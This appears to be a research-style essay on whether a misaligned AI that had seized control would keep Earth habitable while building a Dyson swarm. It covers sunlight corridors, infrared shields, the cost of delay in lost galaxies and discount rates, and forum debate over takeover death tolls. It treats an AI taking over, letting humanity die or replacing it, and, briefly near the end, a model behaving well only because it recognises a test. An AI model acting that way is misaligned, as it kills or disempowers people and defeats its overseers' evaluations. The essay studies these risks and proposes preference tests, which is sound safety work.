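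Even without those layers, the delay would be short. A growing swarm that gave up 0.7% of its light would reach any given output about a hundredth of a doubling time later. That is two or three days if the swarm doubles every eight months, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, and less than three hours if it doubles every ten days.

### Why the gap can't simply follow Earth

A hole in a formation of collectors would not be enough to keep Earth lit, because objects closer to the Sun orbit faster. A collector at Mercury's distance orbits the Sun in 88 days. A hole that moved with the collectors would pass between Earth and the Sun once every 116 days, and part of the Sun would be visible from Earth for about 13 hours each time. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this problem in a note to *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*. They think a gap that follows Earth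 is physically possible but would take some effort.

The empty band has a similar problem. The plane of any ordinary orbit passes through the centre of the Sun, so a collector on a tilted orbit must cross the plane of Earth's orbit twice per revolution. Collectors that coast therefore can't cover the rest of the sphere without passing through the band. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki 2025) makes the same point about collisions, that any two circular orbits of the same size must cross because both are great circles on one sphere.

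*Timed orbits* would let collectors cross the band only when Earth is elsewhere. A collector 59.4 million km from the Sun, slightly farther out than Mercury, completes an orbit in exactly a quarter of a year, so it returns to the same places on the same dates every year. About 3% of the possible positions in such a swarm would take a collector through the corridor at some point in the year. An optimizer could leave those positions empty, and the remaining collectors would never shade Earth as long as they stayed on schedule.

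It could also fill those positions and steer the collectors around the corridor. A collector on a randomly tilted orbit at Mercury's distance would enter the corridor about once every thirty years and take up to five hours to cross it. To avoid this, the collector would have to arrive up to 11 hours earlier or later, which would require changing its speed by about 20 metres per second a year ahead. Reflective collectors wouldn't need engines for this, because they could tilt and let sunlight push them. Sunlight could make the change in about two hours for an iron film weighing 8 grams per square metre, and in about six weeks for Armstrong and Sandberg's much heavier collectors.

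Very light collectors could continuously use the push of sunlight to orbit more slowly than a planet at the same distance. The ratio of this push to the Sun's gravity is called the *lightness number*. As *The Sun Diver* (2020) explains, a sail that faces the Sun moves as if the Sun's gravity were weaker by that fraction. A collector at Mercury's distance would need a lightness number of 0.94 to orbit once a year. It would then keep pace with Earth, and a fixed hole in the formation would stay between Earth and the Sun.

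McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, puts the critical weight for a perfect reflector near the Sun at 1.53 grams per square metre. At that weight, the push of sunlight cancels the Sun's gravity, so the reflector can hover at any distance. A reflector that keeps pace with Earth could weigh about 1.6 grams per square metre at Mercury's distance from the Sun, and 5.6 grams at nine-tenths of Earth's distance.

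These weights include everything the collector carries. An aluminium film 15 nanometres thick reflects light and weighs 0.04 grams per square metre, which leaves room for supports and controls. A panel that absorbs sunlight gets only half the push of one that reflects it, so it would have to weigh half as much. The LightSail 2 spacecraft, launched in 2019, weighed about 156 grams per square metre and had a lightness number of about 0.01. An interstellar sail described in *The Sun Diver* would reach 0.78, but nobody has built it.

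*Bound Orbits of Solar Sails and General Relativity* (2009) also describes how a tilted sail can circle in a plane that misses the Sun. Collectors on such orbits could stay permanently north or south of the empty band. The sideways push needed just outside the band is small, so a reflective collector there could weigh up to about 80 grams per square metre. The limit falls to about 2 grams per square metre thirty degrees from the band. McInnes suggests stacking these orbits in parallel to reduce collisions.

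Hovering collectors need some control to stay in place, because a lone reflector hovering far from the Sun will drift away if nudged. McInnes shows that a dense cloud of reflectors can correct itself, since one that drifts outwards gets more shade from the others and falls back. But his model assumes a uniform cloud all round the star, and reflectors along the edge of a corridor would be in different conditions.

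| Design at Mercury's distance | Share of the swarm's light given up | The same loss over a year, in time at the Sun's full output | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving gap | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 minutes | Steering, or very light collectors |
| Empty band | 0.7% | 2.7 days | Very light collectors |
| Timed orbits | About 3% | 11 days | Orbits that repeat every year |

All three options give up far more light than the usual 14-millisecond delay estimate assumes, but losing even 3% would delay a growing swarm by less than a twentieth of its doubling time. The moving gap causes the least delay, and it doesn't need exotic materials if the collectors can steer.

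### Heat from the swarm

A swarm has to radiate away nearly all the energy it collects. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) accounts for the heat that collectors radiate inwards, which crosses to the other side of the swarm or returns to the star. This heat can't build up inside the swarm indefinitely, so in a steady state the swarm sends out as much power as it receives from the Sun. If it radiates evenly in all directions, Earth receives as much power in infrared as it now receives in sunlight.

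Earth would also absorb a larger share of the swarm's heat than of sunlight, because it reflects 29% of sunlight but very little infrared. The swarm's heat would add about 340 watts per square metre, averaged over Earth's surface, to the 240 watts it already absorbs from the Sun. With the corridor open, the total would be about 580 watts, nearly two and a half times as much as now. That is far above the runaway greenhouse limit of about 300 watts, so the oceans would probably boil away, even though Balbi and Lingam's simple formula gives an average surface temperature of only about 86 °C.

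With the corridor closed, Earth would be dark but not necessarily frozen. If it absorbed 340 watts per square metre and radiated the same amount, its temperature would be

T = (340/σ)^(1/4) ≈ 278 K

or about 5 °C, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Today's surface is warmer than this because sunlight passes through the air and heats the ground, and greenhouse gases then slow the heat's escape. Infrared from a swarm would heat much of the air from above, which largely removes that advantage. Some would still reach the ground, especially from a full swarm at Mercury's distance, whose outer surface would be at about 360 °C. The surface could then be warmer than 5 °C.

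Soares's prediction that people would freeze behind a swarm therefore assumes that the swarm's heat goes somewhere else. If no heat arrived at all, Earth would at first lose enough heat to cool the top 100 metres of the ocean by 1 °C every two weeks, so most of the sea surface would approach freezing within a year. The deep ocean would take far longer, and a growing cover of ice would slow its cooling further. But plants would die in the dark at any temperature, and so would almost everything that depends on them.

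An optimizer could also send energy away permanently, for instance by launching probes. A commenter on *What are efficient Dyson spheres probably made of?* guessed that Earth would average −60 °C if the swarm re-radiated two-thirds of the Sun's energy. The formula above gives −22 °C, which is still cold enough to freeze the sea. Another commenter replied that a swarm used for computing re-radiates everything it absorbs, but at a lower temperature.

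A partial swarm can make Earth both darker and hotter. If collectors spread evenly around the Sun blocked 10% of its light, Earth would absorb 24 watts less sunlight per square metre but 34 watts more infrared. The net gain of 10 watts per square metre would be five times the heat ceiling, which is 10¹⁵ watts across the whole Earth, or about 2 watts per square metre. To stay below that ceiling with a full swarm and an open corridor, an optimizer would have to cut the infrared reaching Earth by more than 99%.

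### Sending the heat elsewhere

A flat radiator emits almost no heat from its edge. The Sun, a collector and Earth always lie in one plane, so a radiator in that plane is edge-on to both the Sun and Earth. It could avoid heating Earth without catching any sunlight, and would only have to turn slowly as Earth moved. To stay within the heat ceiling, radiators would have to remain within about a sixth of a degree of the correct angle and have thin or well-insulated edges.

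Getting the heat into the radiators is difficult because a solar panel at Mercury's distance is hot over its whole surface and radiates from both faces. Mirrors would be easier to manage, since they absorb little and could focus sunlight on compact power stations with radiators that turn. Armstrong and Sandberg's design already works this way. Protecting Earth would require additional pipes, joints and better insulation, but compact power stations need heavy radiators anyway.

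A shield near Earth could do the same without changing the swarm. From Earth, a full swarm at Mercury's distance would appear as a disc about 46 degrees wide, 85 times as wide as the Sun. A ring-shaped mirror between Earth and the swarm could hide the swarm and let sunlight through the hole in the middle. At 2.36 million km from Earth, where an ordinary sunshade can be lightest, the mirror would need a radius of about a million km.

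A mirror scaled up from the reflective sunshade that Marazzato and colleagues studied would have a mass of roughly 120 trillion tonnes, less than a millionth of Mercury's mass and about 0.04% of the mass of a full swarm made from thin iron film. If the mirror absorbed 2% of the infrared and re-emitted half of that towards Earth, it would still let through more than 3 watts per square metre, so it would need a second layer or a better coating. An optimizer could also offset leaks by making the sunlight corridor slightly too narrow. An empty band 6% narrower would hide thin slices at the edges of the Sun's disc and dim Earth by up to 2%.

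Either method would add much less than one doubling to the work of building a swarm. But building the shield late would be a serious mistake, because the swarm would be emitting dangerous amounts of infrared by the time it covered a few per cent of the sphere.

### A swarm beyond Earth's orbit

Collectors farther from the Sun than Earth would never block Earth's sunlight, so an optimizer could place them there without leaving a corridor. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) concluded that life on Earth could survive a sphere of solar panels with no corridor only if the sphere lay beyond Earth's orbit. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, Peters found that smaller spheres would either run too hot to generate power efficiently or take too much of Earth's sunlight.

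Solar cells lose efficiency as they warm. pv magazine reports that at Earth's distance from the Sun, the sphere would be at about 400 kelvin (127 °C), and the best material could convert at most 25% of the light. A larger sphere would be cooler and more efficient but would need more material.

Even a larger sphere would overheat Earth if it were complete. The planet would receive heat from the sphere in every direction, including on the night side, as well as sunlight. Universe Today gives the warming as 140 °C. Peters's compromise is a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, covering 22% of the sky around the Sun. It would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 °C.

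The real warming might be greater than Peters's figure of 3 °C, which he told pv magazine came from a straightforward energy balance. In Balbi and Lingam's simple balance formula, 3 °C corresponds to about 10 watts per square metre. If Peters's figure leaves out feedbacks from water vapour and melting ice, that much heat could eventually warm Earth by more than 7 °C. He acknowledges that such a sphere would require a way to control the planet's temperature.

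Building the swarm farther from the Sun would also slow an optimizer's expansion. At 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight is about a thirtieth as strong as at Mercury, so collecting the same amount takes thirty times the area. That is five extra doublings, or more than three years if the swarm doubles every eight months. The weaker sunlight would probably lengthen each doubling as well. Peters's partial sphere would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 40% of the mass of Mercury. Leaving a corridor through a swarm near Mercury would cause far less delay.

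### Mirrors and lamps

The optimizer could also close the corridor and deliver light to Earth some other way. Commenters on *What are efficient Dyson spheres probably made of?* suggested that an AI kind enough to spare Earth would probably also beam it some "reconstituted sunlight".

Mirrors can reduce the loss only to a limited extent, because no arrangement of them can make sunlight look brighter than the surface of the Sun. To provide normal daylight, they have to fill as much of Earth's sky as the Sun does now. At Mercury's distance, that means a group of mirrors with a radius of about 430,000 km, the same as the corridor. Mirrors near Earth could be much smaller, but they would need their own clear path to the Sun. That path could lie well outside the plane of Earth's orbit, where it might be easier to keep clear.

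Lamps avoid this limit because they can be brighter than the Sun. They can also leave out the infrared half of sunlight, which plants don't use, so they would need to deliver only about 9 × 10¹⁶ watts. If the swarm turned a third of its sunlight into electricity and the lamps turned half of that into light, they would use as much energy each year as the Sun emits in about 43 milliseconds. A moving gap in the swarm at Mercury's distance would instead give up seven minutes of the Sun's output each year.

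The lamps would also release about 9 × 10¹⁶ watts of heat. At 5 kilograms per kilowatt, the radiators needed to remove it would weigh over 400 billion tonnes. That is vast by today's standards, but the infrared shield would weigh nearly 300 times as much. Earth would still need warmth to replace the missing half of sunlight, and the swarm could provide it by letting through roughly a third of its infrared. The optimizer would then have to control light and heat separately, and small errors in either could change the climate.

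Life on Earth depends on the timing and spectrum of sunlight as well as its power. Plants and animals use day length to time flowering, migration and breeding, and many insects and birds see ultraviolet. Lamps placed between Earth and the Sun could reproduce day, night and the seasons, and could include some ultraviolet. But nobody has tested whether a forest or an ocean would thrive under them, whereas a corridor would leave Earth with the light its species are adapted to.

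Lamps are also the riskiest option. If they failed, the whole planet would go dark at once, and photosynthesis would stop until someone repaired them or opened a corridor. Lamps would save only a tiny amount of time or energy over a well-designed corridor, though an optimizer might still prefer them for that saving.

### Upkeep

A corridor needs maintenance for as long as the swarm exists. In a full swarm with a moving gap, Earth loses roughly the same share of its sunlight as the share of collectors that fail to move aside. If 1% of them stopped steering and nobody removed them, Earth would lose about 1% of its light. That could cool the surface by nearly 2 °C, based on the same carbon dioxide scaling used for the heat ceiling. If those collectors also stopped controlling their heat, the infrared they sent towards Earth could more than cancel the cooling.

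The optimizer would have to maintain most of the swarm anyway to prevent collisions. Lacki calculates that if nobody controlled the collectors in a full swarm of randomly arranged orbits at Earth's distance, each would collide with another in about two months, on average. The fragments would hit other collectors, and this chain of collisions could grind the swarm down within about two days. Closer to the Sun, where orbits are shorter, the first collisions would come sooner.

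Lacki suggests placing the collectors in circular orbits whose tilt changes gradually with distance from the Sun, so that neighbours move in nearly the same direction. Most of the space in the swarm would then stay empty. Jupiter's gravity would still destroy an untended swarm within several hundred thousand years, according to Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025). Timed orbits would probably need correction much sooner, because a collector only a few hours off schedule could start to shade Earth.

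Maintaining the corridor would add little to the work of maintaining the swarm, because the tracking system that prevents collisions could also keep collectors out of the corridor, and the same repair craft could remove dead ones. But before abandoning the swarm, an optimizer would have to dismantle it or move it to safe orbits, since debris from a collapse would spread into the corridor.

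## What a month or a year of delay is worth

A patient optimizer would lose very little by waiting. A month's delay would put about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable galaxies out of range, and a year's delay about one part in 5 billion. An impatient optimizer could lose tens of millions of times as much from a month's delay, and an optimizer with a rival could fall to half the rival's size.

### How galaxies slip out of reach

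Distant galaxies are moving away from Earth because the space in between is expanding, much as marks on a rubber band separate when someone stretches it. The expansion is accelerating, so a probe that leaves later may never reach a galaxy that it could have reached by leaving today. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates how quickly galaxies move out of reach. It uses the standard model of cosmology, in which a constant "dark energy" drives the acceleration and distances eventually double every 12 billion years.

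The calculation is easiest on a map that stretches with space, so that each distant galaxy keeps a nearly fixed position. Light slows down on this map as time passes, because the real distance between any two points keeps growing. Ord finds that light which set out at the Big Bang could cover at most 62.9 billion light years of the map, however long it travelled. By now it would have covered 46.4 billion. That leaves

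62.9 − 46.4 = 16.5 billion light years

for anything that leaves Earth today at the speed of light. A sphere of that radius holds about 20 billion galaxies (17.5 billion before Ord rounds the figure). They make up less than 5% of the galaxies within the range of observation.

Each year of waiting takes about one light year off the radius. A sphere that loses a thin outer layer loses three times as large a share of its volume as of its radius, so for a short delay

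share of galaxies lost = 3 × delay / 16.5 billion years

This is, on average, about one part in 5 billion a year, or three galaxies. Gravity holds many galaxies together in groups and clusters, and the members of a group go out of reach at about the same time. A one-month delay would therefore most likely lose no galaxies, but it could occasionally lose a whole group.

The loss stays small for millions of years. Ord estimates that waiting a million years would put 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would still be within reach.

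All this depends on how dark energy behaves. If the universe's expansion stopped accelerating, an optimizer might be able to reach an unlimited number of galaxies, and waiting would put none of them out of range. If dark energy grew stronger with time, the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, which would give the optimizer a deadline. Ord reports that measurements fit the standard model to within about 10% but don't yet exclude the alternatives.

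The optimizer could lose more by waiting if other civilisations are also expanding. Suppose its probes would meet alien probes of the same speed a billion light years away in every direction. A year's delay would bring that border about half a light year closer, and the optimizer would lose 1.5 parts in a billion of its territory. That is eight times the loss from cosmic expansion alone, but still tiny.

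### Which published figures fit

Forum discussions contain several figures for the loss, and they look inconsistent. The table compares them with Ord's numbers.

| Published figure | Source | By Ord's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A month loses one part in a trillion | Comment on *Quick polls on AGI doom* | 15 parts in a trillion |
| Up to a year or so loses about one part in a billion | Greenblatt, under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* | 0.2 parts in a billion for one year |
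| Killing humans gains between a trillionth and a billionth | Christiano, under *But why would the AI kill us?* | A delay of between 2 days and 5.5 years |
| One galaxy lost every few years | Forum discussions | Three galaxies lost every year |
| 100,000 stars lost every second | Forum discussions | Roughly 6,000 to 600,000 |

The figure of one part in a trillion is too low for a one-month delay by a factor of about 15, and would be right for a delay of two days. Greenblatt's figure is too high for a one-year delay by a factor of about five, but he offered it as a rough upper estimate. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and the loss from a month's delay is well within his range.

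The loss could be as slow as one galaxy every few years if fewer galaxies are reachable. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post about futures in which people survive with little power, uses Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of about 4 billion reachable galaxies. At Ord's proportional rate of loss, one of those would become unreachable every 16 months. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach only an eighth as many galaxies as probes near the speed of light, and by Ord's count one would be lost every two and a half years. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would take about three centuries to lose one. The share lost per year is nearly the same at any speed above about 2% of the speed of light.

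Estimates of the stars lost to delay vary because nobody knows how many stars there are. Ord puts the number within reach at between 10²¹ and 10²³. His figure of thousands of stars lost per second fits the lower end of that range, while 100,000 per second fits the middle.

### Patience and risk

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher then at Oxford, made an early and influential argument about what is lost through delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which counted potential lives instead of galaxies. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10¹³ stars, that each could power 10⁴² computing operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ of them. On those assumptions, every second of delay loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. If each star instead supported ten billion people with ordinary bodies, the loss would still exceed ten trillion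 lives a second.

Bostrom argued against haste despite these numbers, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could affect would last for years or decades. A one-percentage-point cut in the risk of never settling space would therefore be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's figures give about 50 million years, the time the reachable universe takes to shrink by 1%.

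Bostrom was advising utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible. The same arithmetic applies to an AI with different goals, as long as it values resources in proportion to their quantity, regardless of when it gets them. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster, or the project more likely to succeed, by one part in 5 billion. A patient optimizer might well spend years testing its probes for an improvement that small. If its industry had to wait for those tests anyway, some of the delay from sparing Earth would add nothing to the wait.

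The same reasoning could also count against sparing people. Christiano thought that an advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity well below one in a billion. But to a patient optimizer, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is as bad as a delay of five and a half years. Even a very small danger from living people could therefore matter more to it than the month or year it would take to spare them. Christiano was considering serious inconvenience, which is much less than losing everything, so the risk of total loss may be far smaller than one in a billion.

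An AI that wanted to do as much computing as possible might claim its galaxies early and then leave most of them idle while space cooled. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, so the same energy could support more computing later. Ord calculates that it could in principle support a trillion times as much in 500 billion years as it does now, although other limits on hardware may apply long before that. Such an AI would lose very little from a month's delay at the start, apart from the galaxies that went out of reach.

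### What impatience does to the price

So far, a gain in ten billion years has counted as much as the same gain today. An agent with a *discount rate* values later gains less, by a fixed percentage for each year it has to wait. If a delay makes everything it will ever gain arrive late, then approximately

share of value lost = discount rate × delay

At 1% a year, a month's delay loses about 8 parts in 10,000, more than 50 million times the loss from receding galaxies. The last column of the table shows how long an AI would wait if it were willing to give up a billionth of everything it valued.

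| Discount rate per year | Value lost in a month | Delay it would accept for a billionth |
|---|---|---|
| None (receding galaxies only) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.5 years |
| 0.0012% | 1 part in a million | 44 minutes |
| 0.1% | 8 parts in 100,000 | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 8 parts in 10,000 | 3 seconds |
| 10% | 8 parts in 1,000 | 0.3 seconds |

The 0.0012% rate comes from *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Greenblatt writes that very slight caring may not save people if a month's delay loses the AI much more than one part in a million, or about 0.0012% a year. This threshold looks too high, because he describes slight caring as a willingness to spend between a trillionth and a billionth of one's resources. Even at the upper end of that range, an AI would accept a month's delay only if its discount rate were below 0.0000012% a year.

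Discounting also changes which resources the AI is hurrying to get. At 0.0012% a year, the value of a future gain halves every 58,000 years. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so its resources would be worth about a ten-trillionth of what they would be worth here and now. Such an AI would care almost entirely about the Milky Way. It would hurry to get nearby resources sooner, because galaxies slipping over a horizon billions of light years away would be worth almost nothing to it.

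An AI can behave impatiently without an explicit discount rate. Suppose that, until it is secure, it faces a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing everything. A month's delay in becoming secure would then reduce the value it expects by as much as a 0.1% annual discount rate would. Greenblatt also notes that several kinds of preference could have the same effect as a high discount rate.

He takes some comfort that impatience makes a takeover less likely. An impatient AI would have more reason to accept a deal with people, because much of what it wants could lose its value before a takeover was complete. This helps only if taking over is slow. An AI that could seize control in a week would lose little to the delay, even at a discount rate of 10% a year.

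A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* worried that a superintelligence with any discount rate might finish its immediate projects first, such as turning the living world into computers, even if it slightly preferred that humanity survive. The reply was that a stingy AI could restart humanity later from saved genetic data and internet archives. That would cause almost no delay, but everyone now alive would die, along with any species whose genes the AI hadn't recorded.

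Even a patient AI loses a lot by delaying if it has rivals, which is why Greenblatt and Christiano both treat races as an exception. If two AIs double in size every month and one of them pauses for a month, it will be half the size of the other for as long as both keep doubling. If they later divide the reachable universe in proportion to their size, the AI that paused will get a third of it instead of half. That loss is about 20 billion times the loss from receding galaxies. The effect is weaker when growth is slower. With a doubling time of one year, the AI that paused would be only 6% smaller than its rival. If both accepted the same pause and could check that the other kept to it, neither would fall behind.

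### A tiny fraction or whole galaxies

A patient optimizer without rivals would still have to decide whether keeping Earth habitable was worth the galaxies it would lose by delaying. Greenblatt and his critics disagree about what an AI that cared slightly about people would choose, and Ord's numbers make their positions easier to compare.

An AI that cares in Greenblatt's sense, by being willing to spend a small share of whatever it has, spares Earth if

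share it is willing to spend > galaxies lost / galaxies within reach

For a month's delay, a share of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ is enough. His critics have in mind an AI that values outcomes linearly, so that two galaxies are worth exactly twice as much to it as one. It spares Earth only if

value of a living Earth, measured in galaxies > galaxies lost

To accept a month's delay, this AI would have to value Earth more than it values a quarter of a galaxy, or at least 15 billion stars by Ord's count. The billions of other galaxies that remain don't affect this comparison, but the speed of its probes does. At a tenth of the speed of light, the AI would lose a thousandth as much, or at least 15 million stars.

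Ord says in *The Precipice* (2020) that the relative loss is the one that matters. This doesn't settle the dispute in Greenblatt's favour, because Ord is weighing delay against benefits that affect every galaxy at once, such as faster spacecraft or a better chance of success. The benefit of sparing Earth doesn't grow with the number of galaxies, so a linear AI could agree with Ord about waiting for better probes and still refuse to delay to spare Earth.

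In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one critic accepted that people, and groups whose members have to bargain with each other, often spend a small share of their resources on minor concerns. But the critic thought this poorly described AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. Another called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to be as insensitive to scale as humans are, arguing that this would badly damage its general abilities.

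Greenblatt replied that an AI could have preferences about how it treats beings that already exist, as well as about how matter ends up arranged. He said he wasn't assuming that extra galaxies become less valuable or that AIs like variety. He accepted that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans, but didn't think it was obvious that every advanced mind would be like that.

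A third critic estimated how much computing power an AI would give up to keep one person alive. Supporting a person might take a hundred times their weight in material. Near the limits of physics, a computer made from that material could perform about 10³⁹ operations in one second, which would take all of today's computers about three billion years. Greenblatt asked whether humans would kill aliens who wanted to keep their planet rather than let anyone turn it into computers. The critic responded with the example of a species whose morality tells it to build a machine that will turn everyone, including the children, into paperclips. Many people would want to stop that species, by force if necessary. Human respect for what other beings want has limits, and an AI's respect might have different limits.

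One objection is that sparing Earth during an industrial expansion takes many decisions over months or years, and at each one the AI could change its mind in favour of something it wants more. A slight preference for sparing Earth might be enough if it took only one decision. The problem is serious for an AI that makes each decision separately, but an AI that could bind itself to a rule at the start would avoid it.

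An AI's slight concern for people might also have to compete with many other concerns. A commenter suggested that an AI could care about almost endless other things as much as humanity, or that it could consider people each time it allocated some resources and always find a slightly better use. The first possibility is less threatening than it sounds, because a million causes that each received a billionth of the resources would use only a thousandth of the total. The second is linear valuation again, and people would get nothing.

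Small preferences could also be harmful. An AI with a slight preference for curing all cancer, making Earth beautiful or filling it with law-abiding citizens could remake the planet to satisfy that preference. Greenblatt estimated an 8% chance that an AI's active preferences about people would lead to many deaths, and a 4% chance that they would lead to extinction. He added that an AI could use Earth for something else and still keep people alive with few resources. That is true if people live in shelters, but it would not protect forests and oceans.

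An AI that cared about whales as much as people might protect the planet better. Protecting people would then be only part of a much larger task, but if the AI had to protect every species and the ecosystems they depend on, leaving Earth intact could be easier than building shelters for all of them.

### Greenblatt's changing odds

In his original post, Greenblatt thought there was perhaps an 85% chance that an AI which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He saw about a 20% chance that something, such as impatience or a race, would stop a small motive from being enough. Together these gave roughly a 70% chance that a small motive would exist and be enough. Allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimated a 15% chance that industrial expansion would cause human extinction.

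He became less optimistic during the discussion and raised his estimate of the chance of something like extinction from industrial expansion to about 25%. He put a 35% chance on AIs caring enough about people to spend more than one part in 10 billion of their resources on them. By Ord's numbers, spending that share is equivalent to a delay of about six and a half months for a patient AI. That would cover the four-month delay that a heat ceiling might cause if each of nine doublings took two weeks longer in space, but not a full year.

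Greenblatt relied more on trade than on kindness. He thought it about 75% likely that trade would give AIs a reason to spend that much, if they cared about such bargains and nobody offered more for a different outcome. The trading partners could be aliens the AIs met later, or distant beings they never contacted, with each side acting on a prediction of what the other would do in return (*acausal trade*). Critics replied that such partners might prefer a well-preserved digital copy of humanity, or some improved version of it, in which case the trade would give the AIs no reason to leave Earth's oceans alone.

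He has changed his estimates before. In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and he later lowered this to perhaps 20%. Those figures cover every cause of death, so they aren't directly comparable with the ones for industrial expansion. But such large changes suggest that none of his numbers is firmly grounded.

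### What tests of AI preferences could show

Both sides rely mainly on comparisons with people. One critic objected that Greenblatt's argument from human behaviour generalises from a single example. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a more specific reason for hope, which is that language models learn from human writing and so may pick up some human reluctance to let another intelligent species die out.

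Researchers could test some of this directly by giving an AI control of resources in a simulated economy and letting it give some up to protect a weaker group that already exists. They could then repeat the test with a thousand times the resources. An AI that spends a fixed share would give up a thousand times as much, while a linear one would give up no more. Running the test before and after heavy reinforcement learning would show whether the training makes models more linear, as the first critic expects.

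The AI should also have to act on its choice over a long project, with repeated chances to reverse it, to test the objection that slight preferences don't survive long plans. Other versions of the test could offer to replace the weaker group with happier or more capable beings. Some could put an ecosystem at risk instead of people, since an AI that protected people but readily replaced their forests would not keep a living Earth.

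Impatience would be much harder to measure. An experiment might detect a discount rate of 0.1% a year, but an AI willing to give up a billionth would wait a month only if its rate were at least about 80,000 times lower. An AI that showed no impatience in any test could therefore still be far too impatient to spare Earth.

A model that recognises a test may also behave as its developers would like. Even if it behaves honestly, the results would describe only that model, and the AI that eventually controls Earth's industry could be a distant successor with different preferences.
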